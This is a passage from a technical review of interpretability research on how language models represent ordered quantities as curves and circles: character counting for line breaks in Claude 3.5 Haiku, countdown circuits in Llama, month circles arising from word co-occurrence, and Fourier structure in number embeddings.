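To find out how much the need for constant offsets and limited room each contribute to the helix, researchers could retrain GPT-2 with attention that already supplies relative distances, but keep the learned position vectors. The helix should weaken or disappear if it came from constant offsets, but remain if it came from limited room, as long as the network still used the vectors to tell positions apart. Researchers could also keep ordinary attention and vary the number of positions or the room available for them. If limited room causes the helix, more positions in the same room should produce more bends.

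### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line

The most detailed study of a learned position curve is about character counts, which no position encoding supplies. Gurnee and colleagues gave Haiku text wrapped at 50 characters per line. The last line had 42 characters so far, and the next word was to be the name of a chemical element. "Tin" and the space before it would bring the line to 46 characters, which fits. "Aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model would have to start a new line. Because the model receives only tokens, it has to work out the number of characters in the current line, the width of the earlier lines and the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

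Attention heads in the first two layers compute the character count. A typical head multiplies the number of tokens since the last line break by about four characters per token, then corrects this estimate if the tokens are longer or shorter than average. Each first-layer head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the lines point in different directions and the heads respond at different distances from the line break, so the sum of their outputs is a curve. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across both layers reach 0.97.

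The result is the twisting curve in six dimensions described earlier. Gurnee and colleagues also studied it with a feature dictionary, which represents each of a model's internal vectors as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Ten of these features track the character count. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths give a position between them. These ten features alone reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature. Dictionaries of other sizes gave features with very similar ranges.

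The model stores the width of earlier lines on a similar curve, at the tokens that end those lines. An attention head compares the count with the width by multiplying the two curves by its two matrices. This rotates one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. If the offset is five, a count of 45 lines up with a width of 50, and a count of 95 with a width of 100. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break whenever the current line is nearly full, whatever the width. This is the same operation as looking back k tokens, but applied to two different quantities, the count and the width.

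One such head gives nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17, so the model uses sets of about three heads with different offsets. Each head responds most to changes in a different range of characters remaining, and adding their outputs gives an evenly spaced curve for that count. Two dimensions hold 92% of the curve's variation.

Near the end of the network, the curves for the characters remaining and the length of the likely next word are only slightly bent and lie in almost perpendicular directions. Adding the two vectors therefore gives a point on a rough grid, and a flat boundary through the grid separates the words that fit from those that don't. Gurnee and colleagues fitted this boundary to average vectors. When they applied it to real text, it ranked a position where a line should break above one where it shouldn't about 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from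 the model's guesses about the next word.

The curve takes many heads to build, so any efficiency gain has to come later, when a few heads can compare any count with any width and a flat boundary is enough for the decision.

### Testing the mechanism

Gurnee and colleagues deleted the character-count subspace at one early layer. This substantially worsened predictions where the next token was a line break but had little effect elsewhere. Deleting the subspace for characters remaining had the same selective effect. They also changed the model's prediction by replacing the average vector for one number of remaining characters with the average vector for a different number. In the earlier experiment on the 42-character line, they changed the count in three neighbouring layers and on the last two tokens, so that the two counts stayed consistent.

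These tests show that Haiku uses the subspaces. They provide weaker evidence about the curve, because every replacement vector came from the curve. The experiments didn't test whether the later heads could work equally well with the counts arranged differently.

The researchers also used the mechanism to predict an error. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in code diffs, where it would make sense to restart the count. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the prose about aluminum, the heads attended to it, which disrupted the prediction of a line break that originally had a probability of 0.79. Of the 180 two-character strings they tested, most left the line break as the most likely token. The few that greatly reduced its probability were mostly code symbols, and strings that drew more attention away from the previous line break tended to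 reduce it more.

### Ripples from limited room

The curve bends more than comparing counts seems to require, since a plain circle or a single turn of a helix can also slide along itself. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra bends ripples and attribute them to limited room. Theirs is the clearest statement of the packing account.

They start from the ideal table of similarities mentioned earlier, here for 150 values around a circle. Neighbouring values are similar, so a small error in the count does little harm. A model can match the table exactly with 150 dimensions, but with fewer, the best approximation in squared error keeps only the strongest eigenvectors, which are sine waves because the table has shift symmetry.

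If only very close neighbours should be similar, the slowest waves all have nearly equal eigenvalues. Keeping the constant and the first m pairs of waves gives two values separated by an angle θ a similarity of

(1 + 2cos θ + 2cos 2θ + … + 2cos mθ) / (2m + 1).

| Angle between values | 0° | 36° | 72° | 108° | 144° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 dimensions (m = 1) | 1 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.13 | −0.21 | −0.33 |
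| 5 dimensions (m = 2) | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 7 dimensions (m = 3) | 1 | 0.37 | −0.23 | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.14 |

Each added pair makes values 36° apart easier to distinguish. The new waves complete two or three turns while the first completes one, and bend the circle into a rippled loop. They also make the similarity between values drop below zero and then rise again as the distance grows. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern, known as ringing, in Haiku's average vectors, in the features and in probes for the character count.

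They got the same pattern from a simulation that didn't use eigenvectors. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on each side in the sequence and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled loop, and the table of similarities between them showed two rings. More dimensions or a narrower zone of attraction produced more ripples. In three dimensions, the loop looked like the seam of a baseball.

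Other details fit too. The similarities become more sharply peaked from one layer to the next, and the ringing gets stronger, as expected if the model is separating neighbouring counts more finely. The number of characters remaining covers a smaller range than the character count and takes up fewer dimensions. For the character count, pure sine waves explain at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, which are the best possible. Some gap is expected because the counts get closer together as they rise, so their shift symmetry isn't exact.

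But the account assumes much of what it is meant to explain, because the waves follow from an ideal table of similarities that the researchers chose. The table might reflect what later layers need, the noise in the model's counting, or how similar the contexts of neighbouring counts are in the training text. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a related result by Prieto and colleagues, who produced a circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features. Those correlations also need an explanation.

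It is also unclear how scarce room is in the residual stream, which has far more than six dimensions but has to carry much besides character counts. One could test this directly by training models of different widths on the same wrapped text and counting the waves each one uses. If scarce room limits the number of waves, wider models should use more of them.

### A packed curve need not slide

Packing alone doesn't explain how an attention head can line up each count with a slightly larger one. That requires a fixed matrix that slides the curve along itself. Gurnee and colleagues point out that rippled curves in general, including those from their simulation, have no such matrix. Haiku's curve does have one, and so does the curve made by keeping the largest eigenvectors. The eigenvector curve has one because each pair of waves lies in its own plane, and turning each plane by the right angle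 moves every value one step.

This counts against the idea that Haiku's curve is just an arbitrary arrangement that keeps the values apart. It doesn't prove that the curve has this shape because later layers compute with it, since the best compression of a table with shift symmetry can also slide, even if no later layer needs it to. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the curve needs more than one dimension so that counts can be compared by rotation, and it goes beyond two to give finer resolution.

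A useful experiment would be to train a network on a task that needs resolution but no comparison, such as reporting only the exact character count. If the resulting curve had ripples but did not slide along itself, that would suggest the sliding in Haiku arose in training because it helps with the comparison.

### Line breaking in open models

Similar curves appear in several models with public weights. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters, then measured how often each model predicted the line breaks and how well a linear probe recovered the character count.

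| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe R² | Variance in top three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (all sizes) | 0.36 | 78.8% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (all sizes) | 0.49 | 98.2% |

GPT-2 is bad at the task and has the least regular curve, as the computation account predicts for a model that doesn't perform the calculation. Model size doesn't explain the poor performance, since GPT-2-XL got 19.7% of the breaks right and the much smaller Pythia-410m got 63.8%. T-Tech suspects the training data is the cause. But if GPT-2 saw little wrapped text, the statistics account would also predict a poor curve. The curve also doesn't closely track performance. Pythia-160m represents the character count as clearly as Pythia-410m but predicts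 far fewer breaks, so a model can represent the count without using it well.

T-Tech also measured how fast the curve turns in its first two components. In Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, one full turn takes 154 to 155 characters, close to the 150-character width of the test documents. The strongest components of a smooth open curve are slow waves that stretch to fit the range the researchers sample, so this length is not a fixed period like the period of 10 in the number helix.

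Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this reading in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. In Llama 3.1-8B, an ideal helix with a period of 155 captured 69% of the variance for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when they extended the range to 300. The curve didn't make a second turn in those three dimensions.

Their interventions give mixed evidence on how much the exact shape matters. Deleting the top three principal components of the count at layer 5 raised the model's average error on 150-character lines from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while deleting three random directions had no effect. The researchers then trained small additions to the model's early layers with different targets. Apart from one comparison trained on the model's output, the training only adjusted internal vectors at layer 5. The errors below are averages over widths up to 300.

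| Target of the extra training | Error in characters |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.5 |
| Correct output | 4.6 |
| Ideal helix | 7.3 |
| Character count itself, read by a linear probe | 7.9 |
| Circle without the line | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced line | 8.4 |
| Ideal helix in three random directions | 10.6 |
| Ideal helix in the top three principal components | 13.2 |

Pushing the counts towards a helix nearly halved the error, even though the training never used the correct output. But training the model to make the count easier to read along one direction did almost as well, so most of the improvement came from a more accurate count. This doesn't show that a line would be enough, because that training left the model's existing curve free in all the other directions. In the last row, imposing the ideal helix on the directions where the counts vary most barely helped, which is some evidence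 against the idea that the later layers work best with that shape.

The sharpened helix also did not account for the improvement by itself. When Todd and colleagues copied the three helix coordinates from the improved model into the original, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. Deleting those coordinates from the original model also had little effect on lines within the range used to fit them. The model evidently relies mainly on directions other than the three in which a helix is easiest to read.

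### Counting down in other tasks

Models also compare two curves in tasks other than line breaking. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama 3.1-70B to write sentences of a given number of words that ended in a given word. When the target was below eleven words, the model almost always got the length exactly right. Patching showed that it reads the target length at the token "-word" (as in "10-word sentence") and last uses it there at layer 18. Three attention heads in that layer respond to this token. One is most active fairly early in the sentence, another starts to respond in the middle and the third peaks at the end, so their combined output grows as the sentence nears the target length.

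The same heads also work when the prompt doesn't state a length. After two random strings of equal length, the model predicts that a third will be the same length, and it stores that length at the symbols that close the first two. In prompts with strings of 30 to 50 characters, Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at those symbols with activations from prompts with strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then usually predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length.

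Within these heads, target lengths and current positions lie on two similar curves, aligned so that each position best matches the length equal to it. This resembles what Gurnee and colleagues found in Haiku, a different company's model, on a different task. The patching experiments show where the length information is and that the model uses it, but the evidence for the curves is observational, based on principal components and similarities.

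Llama uses rotary encoding, so its heads can already attend to tokens a fixed distance back. The curves still appear for quantities the encoding doesn't supply, such as string length. The model has to represent these quantities itself before it can compare a position with a target.

### Ordered values without a clean curve

Models do not represent every ordered quantity as a curve like this. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for such curves in Qwen3-4B and two Gemma-2 models. They tested bracket nesting depth, Python indentation, table rows and columns, and the order of magnitude of numbers in text.

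Table columns gave the cleanest result. A single component captured over 90% of the variation between averages, and probe accuracy was 98% or more. Indentation needed two or three components. Number size needed four or five, and its values had no clear order. In the Gemma models, none of the leading dictionary features for number size rose or fell steadily with size. This doesn't contradict the number helix found in other models, because the helix concerns exact values below 100, whereas this test grouped numbers from ordinary text into nine broad classes.

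For bracket depth, one component again holds over 90% of the variation, but in Gemma-2-2B it mostly separates "no brackets" from "some brackets". Depths 2 to 10 have almost identical average vectors, and depth 0 is far from the rest. A single outlying value can give one component a high share of the variance, just as an ordered curve can. The probes got at least 99% of their training examples right but only 53–57% of new ones.

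The attention heads also differed between models. Bassi and Tomar scored how much each head changes the relative distances between values, with 0 meaning no change. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B and 0.33 or less in the Gemma models, although probes could read the indentation equally well in all three models. Qwen's indentation heads kept the levels in order, but its heads for number size scored almost as high while scrambling the order of the values. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that a head is comparing quantities.

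Bassi and Tomar also replaced the top three components with those of another value, which sharply reduced the accuracy of their probes. The drop shows where the information is, but they didn't test whether the replacement changed the models' output.

These tasks are a weak test of the packing account. Each has only 6 to 15 values, compared with 150 character counts, so a model could keep the values apart without bending the curve far. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Haiku larger tables, they did find ripples and ringing for rows and columns, a change in the direction the account predicts.

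## The statistics account: circles and curves inherited from word co-occurrence

The statistics account starts from a table of similarities that researchers can measure by counting how often words appear near each other in text, whereas the packing account starts from a table they chose. If months close together in the calendar also appear together more often, a model that learns those counts will place the months on a circle.

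### From word counts to vectors

The account is easiest to follow in word-embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word a single vector. Training pulls together the vectors of words that often appear near each other and pushes unrelated ones apart. Karkada and colleagues build on an earlier result that this procedure approximately fits the inner products of the vectors to a table M with entries

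M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)·P(j)) / (½·(P(i, j) + P(i)·P(j))).

Here P(i) is the frequency of word i, and P(i, j) is the frequency with which i and j occur within a few words of each other. If a pair occurs r times as often as it would by chance, its entry is 2(r − 1)/(r + 1), which is 0 for r = 1, 0.67 for r = 2 and 1 for r = 3.

As in the packing account, the best fit in d dimensions keeps only the d strongest eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. If there are enough dimensions and no eigenvalue is negative, the inner product of any two month vectors equals the entry for those two months, so the month entries form the months' Gram matrix.

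The researchers measured these entries in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, using the 25,000 most frequent words. They counted pairs up to 16 words apart and gave closer pairs more weight. The entry for two months depended mainly on the number of months between them, so this part of the table has shift symmetry. The lemma in the first section then implies that the month vectors are made of cosine and sine pairs.

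### How strong each wave is

The strength of each wave depends on how quickly co-occurrence falls with distance. For months, it falls roughly exponentially, as exp(−distance/σ), with contributions from both directions around the year added together. Karkada and colleagues use units in which a year has length 2, so one month is 1/6. In the limit of many closely spaced items, the wave that completes n turns a year has amplitude

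a(n) = √(2σ / (1 + π²n²σ²)).

With σ = 0.5, each contribution falls by a factor of about 2.7 every three months, which gives the following amplitudes.

| Turns per year | π²n²σ² | Amplitude | Relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 2 | 9.87 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

The slowest pair is the strongest and produces a flat ring. The third component comes from the next pair and rises and falls twice in each turn around the ring, which bends the ring into a saddle. If σ is only one month, the relative amplitudes become 1, 0.78 and 0.61, and the ring bends more. The packing account also links a narrow range of similarity to a rippled curve.

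The twelve months give too few points to test a curve well, so Karkada and colleagues also treated each of the 365 dates, such as "January 1", as a single word. Plots of one principal component against another followed the predicted curves. The formula predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their overall size, partly because the real table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Among the months, "May" sits off the circle because it is also a verb, and the researchers left it out when they computed the principal components.

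### Years on an open line

Years do not wrap round, but their co-occurrence also falls roughly exponentially with distance. The amplitude formula still holds if a wavenumber k replaces πn. The ends of the line determine which values of k are possible. For the odd-numbered waves, which are sines,

k = (n + 1)π/2 − arctan(σk).

The even-numbered waves are cosines and satisfy a similar condition. If σ is a quarter of the whole range, the first three waves complete 0.73, 1.11 and 1.62 turns. The first rises through most of the range and turns back slightly near the ends, while the second is high in the middle and low towards the ends. Plotted against each other, they trace a horseshoe, and later waves add ripples to it.

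Wikipedia embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020 follow this pattern, apart from kinks around the two World Wars. The kinks appear because so many articles discuss events in the war years that co-occurrence no longer depends only on the interval between two dates.

The waves also explain why a linear probe can read a year from a curve that bends. On a cycle, where the calculation is simplest, a coordinate x between −1 and 1 is a sum of sines:

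x = (2/π)·(sin πx − ½·sin 2πx + ⅓·sin 3πx − …).

A probe can add up whichever of these waves the representation contains. The first sine accounts for 61% of the variation in x, the first three for 83% and the first ten for 94%.

The same reasoning applies to geography. If nearby US states co-occur more often than distant ones, the strongest components should vary slowly across the country. Karkada and colleagues found this pattern in word embeddings, in a model that embeds whole texts, and in Google's language model Gemma 2 2B.

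### A model with no later layers

As noted earlier, the month circle in word embeddings does not come from date calculations. The rippled curves and readable coordinates also do not depend on a network computing with the vectors, because the researchers obtained their embeddings by factoring the co-occurrence table directly, with no attention head or MLP to use them.

Even this model performs an operation, since its inner products must reproduce the co-occurrence table, and waves are the most efficient way to do that in a limited number of dimensions. But counting this as support for the computation account changes what that account claims, because the operation is matching words to their neighbours. It would produce a circle of months even in a model that could never answer "What is five months after November?"

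### Why the circle survives without month pairs

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle of months comes from text that mentions months together, as in lists or ranges such as "March to June". They set each month–month entry in the co-occurrence table to zero, its value at chance, and then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products came close to the original entries. The abstract describes removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but in the experiment the researchers edited the table and left the text unchanged.

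Two winter months must have similar vectors even if the co-occurrence table contains no direct association between them, because the vectors have to match the months' similar associations with many other words. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" appears more often with "August".

The researchers make this precise with a model in which every seasonal word i has a favourite time of year, tᵢ. At time t it appears with probability

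P(i | t) = P(i)·(1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is largest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words depend on one another only through the season, averaging over t gives

P(i, j) = P(i)·P(j)·(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)),

where K depends only on the gap between the two favourite times. The whole table of seasonal words then has shift symmetry, and its main eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of such words. Erasing the month pairs changes only 144 entries. Because no entry in M is larger than 2, this can move an eigenvalue by at most 24, however many seasonal words there are. With enough seasonal words, the strongest eigenvectors barely change.

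The factorisation keeps mainly the patterns that many words share, because it has only 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words. With as many dimensions as words, it could reproduce the zeros exactly.

A smaller experiment supports this explanation. The researchers built a table from the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month pairs set to zero, and the months still formed a circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order.

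### Trees, chords and stars

If shapes come from symmetries in word co-occurrence, a different symmetry should give a different shape. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, tested this on categories. In a hierarchy of organisms, for example, plants divide into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish. Words closer together in such a hierarchy co-occur more often. If co-occurrence depends only on distance in the hierarchy, swapping two matching branches leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged. The table's eigenvectors can then be positive on one branch and negative on the other.

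The theory predicts that broad divisions appear before fine ones. The first component should vary only with depth in the tree, the second should separate plants from animals, and the next two should separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. Nava and Wyart found this order in word2vec embeddings and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score output words. They conclude that the geometry of categories need not come from a mechanism specific to hierarchies.

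Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) proved a general version in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. If a group of operations can carry any word in a family to any other, and applying an operation to both words in a pair leaves their co-occurrence unchanged, then the embeddings consist of entries from the matrices of the group's irreducible representations. The same matrices appear in the group version of the margin theorem, where the network's task is to combine the group's elements. No network has to do that here, because the group is a symmetry of the text's co-occurrence statistics.

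Storan and colleagues applied the theorem to three families:

- **Months.** They used a 17-million-word Wikipedia sample. A table that depends only on the gap between months explained 87% of the variation in the real one. In the plane of the slowest wave, neighbouring months were typically 31° apart, compared with the predicted 30°.
- **Chords.** They counted how often the 24 major and minor chords appear near each other in 371 Bach chorales. One symmetry shifts every chord by the same number of semitones, and another exchanges major and minor chords. A table with both symmetries explained 82.2% of the variation with 19 adjustable numbers, compared with 83.0% for one with 26 numbers and only the shift symmetry. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close.
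- **Stars and constellations.** Other researchers had found that language models place 188 of these objects on a sphere, and had asked whether text statistics could explain it. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the embeddings should consist of spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. The first three harmonics give the sphere itself, and the next five vary twice as fast.

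The chords show why the strength of each wave matters. The strongest wave in the chorales turns 150° per semitone. A fifth is seven semitones, or 1,050°, which is 30° short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart therefore sit next to each other, forming the circle of fifths that musicians use. If chords a semitone apart had co-occurred most, a slower wave would have been strongest.

The table below shows how well the predicted and actual positions agreed after rotation into the best alignment. A cosine of 1 means they point in exactly the same direction.

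| Embedding | Predicted shape | Average cosine | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months, Wikipedia | Two circles | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Chords, Bach | Circle of fifths | 0.98 | not reported |
| Sky, Mistral Large 2 | Sphere | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Sky, Mistral Large 2 | Next five harmonics | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Sky, four star guides | Sphere | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Sky, four star guides | Next five harmonics | 0.39 | 0.27 |

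The high scores for months and chords mostly measure how symmetric the counts are, because the embeddings come directly from the counts, and once the counts are symmetric, the shape follows by algebra. ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chords, gives a somewhat more independent result. It has the same circle of fifths, with an average cosine of 0.91, although the researchers used the model's own similarities to set the details of the prediction.

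The clearest new prediction in the sky result is the harmonics beyond the sphere, since the month circle and the circle of fifths were already known. Five of the seven language models had these harmonics in the predicted order. The match was imperfect. In Mistral Large 2, the first group took up four components instead of three, partly because one component separated stars from constellations.

The evidence that this structure comes from text is weaker. In the Wikipedia sample, co-occurrence barely correlated with position in the sky (0.01). Storan and colleagues chose the four star guides from 24 astronomy books because their counts did correlate with it. The guides show that some text has the required symmetry, but not that the models learned the sphere from it. In simulations, matching the model's sphere took 32 to 64 times as much star-guide text, an amount that a large model's training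 data could plausibly include. The model could also have learned positions from coordinates or explicit descriptions.

Some of Karkada and colleagues' results also explain earlier observations, while others are new predictions. Researchers had already seen month circles, rippled lines and readable coordinates in language models. Karkada and colleagues newly predicted the precise curves that pairs of components trace and the rate at which a probe's error falls as it gets more waves.

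### Distance along the curve

Shift symmetry implies even spacing as well as a particular shape. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives a condition under which distance along a curve matches distance in the concept. For vectors of length one, the squared distance between two points is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. If the similarity between nearby values falls in proportion to the square of their conceptual distance, each small step along the curve is proportional to the corresponding step in the concept. Adding up the steps shows that longer distances are proportional too.

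They tested this on three concepts. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, distance along the curve correlated at 0.97 with distance in the calendar. For colours in the same model, distance along the curve only weakly matched distance around the colour wheel. For the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2, the order was almost perfect, but the spacing was uneven, with recent years further apart.

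The years fitted much better on the scale log(2019 − year), with a correlation of 0.99; 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the gap between 1989 and 1999 is 4.6 times the gap between 1900 and 1910. This conflicts with exact shift symmetry, under which any two ten-year gaps would be equal. The statistics account could explain the difference if the training text distinguishes recent years more finely. However, Modell and colleagues introduced the logarithmic scale after the ordinary one failed and did not derive it from word counts.

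They also suggest a reason for the bending that belongs to the computation account. A linear map can read only the value from a straight line, but it can read many functions of the value from a curve that bends through more dimensions. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, found such functions in Llama 2-7b. Linear probes could approximately separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, and moving the model's state along the time curve changed the release dates it gave for songs, films and books. However, the curves in word embeddings also bend, and word embeddings have no later layers that could use these functions, so this benefit alone doesn't explain the bending.

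### Correlated words do not always give a circle

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress and reconstruct a list of the words in a passage. When the networks compressed 10,000 possible words into 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle. PCA on the month columns of the raw data also gave a circle, so the pattern was in the data before training. Regular patterns in word statistics do not always produce a shape this regular, however.

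In this network, overlap between word vectors can be useful. "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passage, so if their vectors point partly in the same direction, the presence of "December" helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". When all twelve months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" cancel out.

Prieto and colleagues also varied how much room the network had to represent the features in the twelve-feature experiment mentioned earlier. The artificial features had correlations with shift symmetry, and the network had a ReLU at its output.

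| Dimensions | Arrangement of the twelve features |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | Circular structure from the correlations |
| 6 to 10 | Pairs pointing in opposite directions |
| 12 | All perpendicular, with no circle |

The correlations stayed the same, so they alone cannot explain the change. The network used them to reconstruct several features together when it had little room, but when it had more, it kept features apart and used the ReLU to remove interference.

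Weight decay also favours the first solution, because projecting the features onto m dimensions requires a total squared weight of m, while representing all twelve separately requires about 12. In the network trained on real text, clusters of related words faded as the number of dimensions rose from 200 to 800, then returned when the researchers added weight decay. The pattern comes from the text, but limited dimensions and weight decay influence whether the network keeps it.

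This dependence on the number of dimensions may be weaker in word2vec, which is trained to reproduce the associations between words. Placing related words close together helps with that even when there are extra dimensions. The compression network only has to reproduce the words themselves, and with enough dimensions it can do so perfectly by giving each word a separate direction.

### How word counts reach deeper layers

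A language model changes its vectors at every layer, so a circle in the embeddings may not survive in later layers. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, suggest how word co-occurrence statistics can carry through to those layers. On average over many texts, attention gives the vector for "October" information from the words that tend to appear near it.

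To test how far this holds, they measured the average attention from each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens to the others. They combined these averages with the model's weights to predict each token's average vector at every layer. They repeated the prediction with word co-occurrence in place of measured attention, and with each token processed alone. The table gives the average cosine similarity between predicted and actual vectors.

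| Basis of prediction | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured average attention | 0.907 | 0.830 | 0.816 |
| Word co-occurrence | 0.834 | 0.724 | 0.258 |
| Token without context | 0.797 | 0.686 | 0.521 |

Co-occurrence reproduces much of the average geometry in GPT-2 and Gemma-2, but so does processing each token alone. Adding co-occurrence gives about a third of the improvement that measured attention gives in GPT-2, and about a quarter in Gemma-2. The Qwen figure is hard to interpret because numerical instability in the first layer affected the prediction.

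The order in which models learn fits the statistics account better. In Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, Adler and colleagues replaced the attention output for frequent tokens with an estimate based on averages. During roughly the first hundred training steps, this made almost no difference to the models' predictions, even though they were improving quickly. Later, as the models learned to use the particular context, the same replacement made their predictions worse. The experiment studied attention in general, not circles, but it suggests that average word statistics shape a model before it can perform more elaborate calculations.

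Context can also improve a circle. When Gemma 2 2B receives the word "May" alone, the word's vector lies off the month circle at every layer. Karkada and colleagues found that with the prompt "The month of the year is May", this distortion fades through the layers. Fixed word counts do not explain the change, because it requires the model to determine which meaning of "May" applies.

### Where the account stops

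Pairwise statistics cannot explain the circles in modular addition. In the full set of sums, every first number appears once with every second number, and every input appears equally often with every answer, so the corresponding entries in M are all zero. The regularity exists only in triples of two inputs and an answer, which is why the learning account needed statistics conditioned on one of the inputs. Prieto and colleagues use a separate term, "value-coding" features, for structure that appears without correlations. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) investigates when meaningful geometry emerges in next-token prediction without co-occurrence.

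Text statistics may also reflect human calculation. People write "due in three months" and "from March to June" because they reason about dates, using a calendar that is cyclic by design. For months, the experiment with erased pairs weakens this objection, since associations with words such as "ski" are enough to recover the circle. For numbers, the objection is stronger. People count in tens, round to multiples of five and set prices accordingly, so periods of 2, 5 and 10 in text may exist partly because they make human arithmetic easier. A network could then inherit a shape that is useful for computation even if its own training did not select the shape for that use.

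The evidence from large language models is still mostly correlational. Gemma's representations of the months resemble the curve predicted from Wikipedia, but the seasons affect both what people write and what a model must represent to answer questions about the year. The experiment that erased the month pairs was an intervention, but it tested only word embeddings. A stronger test would change the statistics of the training text, train a language model on the result, and check whether the shapes of its representations change as predicted.

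## What happens to number representations when the text or the task is changed

To test where number representations come from, Fu and colleagues altered the training text in controlled ways, trained a language model on each version and examined its embeddings for the numbers 0 to 999. They also trained networks only on sums, and varied the notation. The representations should change with the text if they come from it, and with the sums if they come from what a network has to calculate.

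### Spikes and separable remainders

As the first section explained, a Fourier spike at period 10 does not guarantee that a linear probe can read a number's last digit, which is its remainder after division by 10. The remainders are called separable when a linear probe can do this.

Counts of how often each number appears in text have Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, as language models' number representations do. But each number has only one count, so the counts don't distinguish 43 from 47 if both appear about equally often. Probes trained on the counts did no better than guessing.

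Several spikes appear together because a pattern that repeats every ten numbers usually also contains faster waves, which complete two, three, four or five turns in ten numbers. The wave with four turns has a period of 2.5. This would also explain the spike that Zhou and colleagues found at that period in GPT-2-XL's number embeddings, although remainders from division by a whole number never repeat with a period of 2.5.

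A small case of the earlier counterexample, A·r + B·m, shows how badly a probe can do. In this case, the numbers 0 to 11 are divided by 3, r is the remainder, m is the number of full blocks, and A = 1.

| Remainder | Positions when B = 0.1 | Positions when B = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 |
| 1 | 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 1, 3.5, 6, 8.5 |
| 2 | 2, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 | 2, 4.5, 7, 9.5 |

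The average positions for the three remainders are 1 apart in both columns, so the power at period 3 is the same. When B = 0.1, two cuts separate the remainders perfectly. When B = 2.5, the remainders run 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 along the line. A linear probe for three classes can divide a line into at most three stretches, so it gets at most 6 of the 12 numbers right. In general, for N numbers and division by T, its accuracy in the interleaved case is at most

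1/T + (T − 1)/N.

For last digits and the numbers 0 to 999, that is 10.9%, compared with 10% for guessing.

The spike in this example does not stand out much, though, because increasing B also adds power at neighbouring periods. For T = 10, the blocks stop overlapping only when B exceeds 9A, and by then the spike is less than 1.24 times as high as its surroundings. Real embeddings can have a much clearer spike and still fail the probe. The Fourier transform pools all 1,000 numbers, so a faint regular pattern adds up while irregular differences mostly cancel. A probe must classify each number from its own vector, where the irregular differences may be far larger than the pattern.

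If number representations have no power at period T, the average vector is the same for every remainder mod T, so no linear probe can classify all the numbers by remainder correctly. Fu and colleagues also conclude that no linear probe can beat guessing, which doesn't follow. For example, with T = 2, if 0, 2 and 4 are at −1, −1 and 2, and 1, 3 and 5 are all at 0, the even and odd numbers have the same average, but a cut at −0.5 classifies five of the six correctly.

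### The same text in different networks

The language models had about 300 million parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. Their tokenizer, from Llama 3, gives each number from 0 to 999 a single token. The researchers trained probes on some of the number embeddings and tested them on the others. They report the results as Cohen's kappa,

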